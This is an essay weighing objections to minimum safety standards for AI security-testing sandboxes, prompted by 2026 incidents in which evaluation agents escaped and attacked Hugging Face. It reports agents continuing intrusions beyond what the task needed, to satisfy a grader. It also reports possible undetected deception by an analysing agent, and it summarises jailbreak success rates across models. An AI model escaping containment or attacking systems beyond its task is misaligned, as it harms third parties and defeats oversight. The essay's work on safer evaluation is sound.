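Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the flags they needed. They kept going because they had read that ExploitGym's grader also checks how an agent got its flag. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra intrusion gained them nothing. A stronger sandbox might have stopped these agents, but it would not have changed what they were trying to do.

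AISI also found serious faults in how Mythos 5 behaved, but still insists that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. AISI has the better argument for now. Researchers can't improve a badly behaved model without running it, and they need somewhere safe to do that. They also can't yet be sure what a model is doing. Sabin reports that the outside investigators at OpenAI had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the attack. The investigators don't believe that this agent deceived them, but they can't confirm it.

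Cotra herself asked for minimum standards, and her warning should affect what goes into them. A standard could require every task to include a way for the agent to report that the task is broken, and forbid testers from scoring an honest report below a failed attempt. OpenAI is already training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification in such cases.

A standard also has to allow for the possibility that no available sandbox will contain some future model. If testers can't show that their containment is likely to work, they should run the test only in a full simulation or not run it.

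### Will a standard go out of date?

Official advice can outlive its usefulness, as it did with password rules. In the early 2000s, NIST guidance encouraged organisations to require complicated passwords and regular password changes. Many people responded by changing only one character each time. NIST reversed the advice in 2017, but some employers still enforced the old rule years later. ISO normally reviews its standards at least every five years, which is far too slow for a rule about frontier models.

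One popular answer is to regulate the result and leave the method open. Aikido, a security vendor, argues that requiring a single method can hold back better defences, and wants policymakers to define safety baselines by outcomes. It has published its own minimum requirements for AI-driven security testing, so it would benefit if regulators chose a similar baseline. But the National Research Council gave the Air Force much the same advice about rockets.

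Outcome-based rules can fail when the agent under test can discover flaws the inspector doesn't know about. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents got out. An inspector enforcing a purely outcome-based rule would probably have tried the known ways out, found them closed and passed the sandbox. The sandbox would have failed immediately under a cruder rule that agents may not share any service connected to the internet.

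Which kind of rule works better therefore depends on whether a test can reveal the failure in advance.

| | Outcome-based version | Prescriptive version | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolation** | An agent can't send data to an unlisted address | Agents may not share a service that is connected to the internet | Both, because a test misses unknown flaws and a design rule misses set-up errors |
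| **Stopping a run** | A staged violation ends within ten minutes | Use a particular kind of monitor and alert | Outcome-based, because a drill can measure it |
| **Internet access** | The risk is acceptable for this model | Make a new decision for every new model | Prescriptive, because AISI had judged the risk acceptable and did not revisit that judgement in time |

Prescriptive rules should expire after a year unless the body responsible renews them. Somebody would then have to defend each rule regularly, though that wouldn't guarantee good rules.

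Choosing how strict the rules should be is harder. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they should be strengthened as models improve, but it still makes seven recommendations towards a common standard. Waiting for agreement would leave each developer to set its own standard.

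### A floor built from existing defences

The nonprofit FAR.AI avoided much of this difficulty by setting only a minimum. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), covers how well a model resists jailbreaks but not how testers should conduct a security evaluation. Timm and colleagues accept that defining adequate security is complicated. They ask only that a model resist readily available attacks, using defences that several developers already have in their products.

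To check this, they assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on four models. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

| | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
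|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Developers can hardly object that the floor is impossible to reach, since two of their competitors have reached it. According to Timm and colleagues, a model that fails lacks defences already common elsewhere, but passing doesn't prove a model secure, partly because they left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. FAR.AI plans to update the floor, now at Version 1.0, as attacks and defences change. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the floor.

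A minimum standard for security evaluations could similarly draw on what testers already do. Anthropic requires its partners to verify the configuration before every test, AISI monitors its tests live, and OpenAI can halt tests centrally. The drafters would have to look for the best protections in use rather than the most common practice, which in the spring of 2026 included open internet access.

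Checking compliance would be harder than it was for FAR.AI. An outsider can remotely send thousands of jailbreaks to a released model, but needs access to the test machines to find out whether an agent can escape from them.

### Will paperwork replace care?

Experience with security certificates gives some reason to worry that a product can meet a standard and still be insecure. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which approved laboratories evaluate products against documented security requirements. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a fairly demanding certificate in 2002, and Microsoft went on fixing serious security holes in it. The requirements assumed that users were well managed and not hostile. Similarly, certifying a sandbox on the assumption that agents cooperate would not show that it can contain a hostile one.

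In 2008, the Cambridge researchers Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson showed that they could tap two widely used card-payment terminals, even though both had passed security evaluations. They blamed the evaluation system as well as the terminals. Manufacturers chose and paid the evaluators, and the reports were secret. AI developers now invite their own assessors and can redact some of the assessors' findings.

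Certification also can't guarantee that staff will respond to an alarm. The American retailer Target passed its payment-card security assessment in September 2013. Two months later, intruders began stealing about 40 million customers' card details. Target's security software raised alerts, but the company did not act on them in time.

Certification can work better when the requirements are few and practical. The British government says that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a scheme built around five basic technical controls, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Part of that difference exists because careful organisations are more likely to apply for a certificate, but its size suggests that certification is more than paperwork.

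AI companies may soon face much more scrutiny of this kind. In January, six months before the accidents came to light, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) called for rigorous third-party assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices. Its contributors included people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now do related work inside the laboratories. These contributors know the subject well, but their organisations could also gain from more auditing.

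The objection largely holds against a standard that a company can satisfy by writing documents. It is much weaker if an inspector can arrive unannounced, have a harmless agent break a rule and time how long the staff take to stop it. To avoid the trouble with the card terminals, someone other than the developer should choose the inspector, and the inspector should publish whether the developer passed.

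### Would identical controls fail together?

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai ask whether different alignment techniques fail in the same conditions. Developers often combine several techniques in the hope that one will work when another doesn't, but this helps much less if they all fail together. Sandboxes have the same problem, as Irregular's customers found.

Suppose each of ten testers has a 5% chance in a given year that a serious sandbox flaw lets an agent escape. If they all use different sandboxes with unrelated flaws, there is a 40% chance that at least one tester has an escape, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they all use the same sandbox and its flaws affect everyone, the chance of any escape is only 5%, but it would happen to all ten.

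In both cases, the average number of testers who have an escape is 0.5 per year. Sharing a sandbox makes accidents rarer but larger. Ten simultaneous break-ins would be harder to contain than ten spread over several years, particularly if they hit the same victim. But more people would examine a shared sandbox for flaws, which might lower the 5% risk, and a single repair could protect everyone.

This is a good argument against requiring every tester to use the same product, but a much weaker one against requiring the same result, because two testers can both block unlisted addresses with different software. The standard could also require the two barriers around a high-risk test to run on different software with separate logins. A mistake in the standard would still affect everyone, which is another reason to keep the rules short and review them regularly.

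### Will testers do less testing, or hide it?

Stricter precautions have already delayed OpenAI's research and AISI's riskiest cyber evaluations. Less testing leaves other people with less information about vulnerabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of them.

The burden would also be heavier for groups that run few tests. Suppose a new test environment takes 30 working days to build and check, and each test in it takes another half-day of approvals. A developer running 100 tests a year would spend less than one day on each, while a university group running two would spend more than 15. The charge of regulatory capture therefore has some merit, whatever the motives of the large companies that support regulation.

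Shared environments would lower the cost for small evaluators but increase the risk that they all fail at the same time. Matching the requirements to the hazard, as the containment scale does, would be better for a university that tests only weak models on sealed machines. Public money could help the few small groups that need to run dangerous tests.

A standard might also make testing less visible to outsiders. If it applied only to "security evaluations", a developer could avoid the rules by running the same tasks as part of training. The standard should therefore apply to any run with a dangerous combination of model, safeguards and access. It should also be no stricter for outside evaluators than for the developer's own staff, or developers will find it easier to do all the testing themselves.

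The worst result would be a developer releasing a dangerous model untested because testing had become too much trouble. This is easier when testing is voluntary, since the developer can skip it. A government that requires developers to test safely should also require them to test before release, at least for the strongest models.

Precautions don't have to stop all useful work. AISI published its fully simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra while it was still preparing to resume its riskiest evaluations. The objection that precautions are too burdensome is a serious argument against applying the heaviest rules to every test, but a weak one against a connection check that takes minutes.

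### What about people who won't comply?

The international network of government AI institutes has ten members, which AISI lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although several companies there publish strong open-weight models.

Open-weight models are a further problem, even in member countries, because anyone with enough computing power can download one, try to remove its safeguards and run hacking tests at home. The developer can't stop the tests by refusing requests, and others may not know they are happening. OpenAI expects open models to be about as capable as its own escaped agents soon. Careful companies might then bear the whole burden of a standard while most of the danger comes from elsewhere.

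For now, a standard could still do a lot, because the accidents made public in 2026 involved a few organisations that American, British or European customers and governments could influence. Irregular comes from Israel, which doesn't belong to the network, but Anthropic and OpenAI can write a standard into their contracts with the company. Other accidents may have gone undisclosed, though, and testers who ignore safety rules are less likely to report their mistakes.

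The benefit would shrink as more testing took place outside the standard. Suppose compliant testers conduct 80% of the hazardous runs, everyone starts with the same accident rate, and the standard prevents 90% of compliant testers' accidents. Total accidents would then fall by 72%, or by 45% if compliant testers conducted only half of the runs. A 45% reduction would still be a large improvement, but companies like Hugging Face would have to rely more on their own defences.

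A free handbook and a ready-made sandbox could help people who test open models, since many presumably want to avoid accidentally attacking a stranger's systems, but neither would stop someone who doesn't care. This objection is correct about the limits of a standard, but it doesn't give the largest developers a reason to take fewer precautions.

### Which kind of standard each objection affects

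The objections count against different kinds of standard, and some count against more than one.

| Objection | Mainly against | How far it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing security rules are enough** | Any new standard | It fails, but a new standard should build on those rules |
| **The models are the real problem** | Any standard for test environments | It fails for now, but the standard needs rules about tasks and a point at which testing stops |
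| **Methods change too fast** | A detailed standard | It succeeds against technical details with no expiry date |
| **Paperwork replaces care** | A detailed standard | It succeeds unless inspectors test what happens |
| **Identical controls fail together** | A detailed standard | It succeeds against naming one product for everybody |
| **Testing becomes too costly** | A compulsory standard | It succeeds against heavy rules for low-risk tests |
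| **Others won't comply** | A compulsory standard | It limits the benefit, more so as open models improve |

The objections to detail are the most convincing. AISI proposes starting with best practice and leaving formal standards for later, which would give testers time to find out which details work before they become binding.

The objections to compulsion are weaker against some duties than others. Requiring dedicated machines for every test could drive a small evaluator out of the field. Requiring a tester to tell a company that an agent has broken into its systems is a small burden by comparison, and doesn't depend on which sandbox the tester uses or whether developers in other countries follow the same rule.
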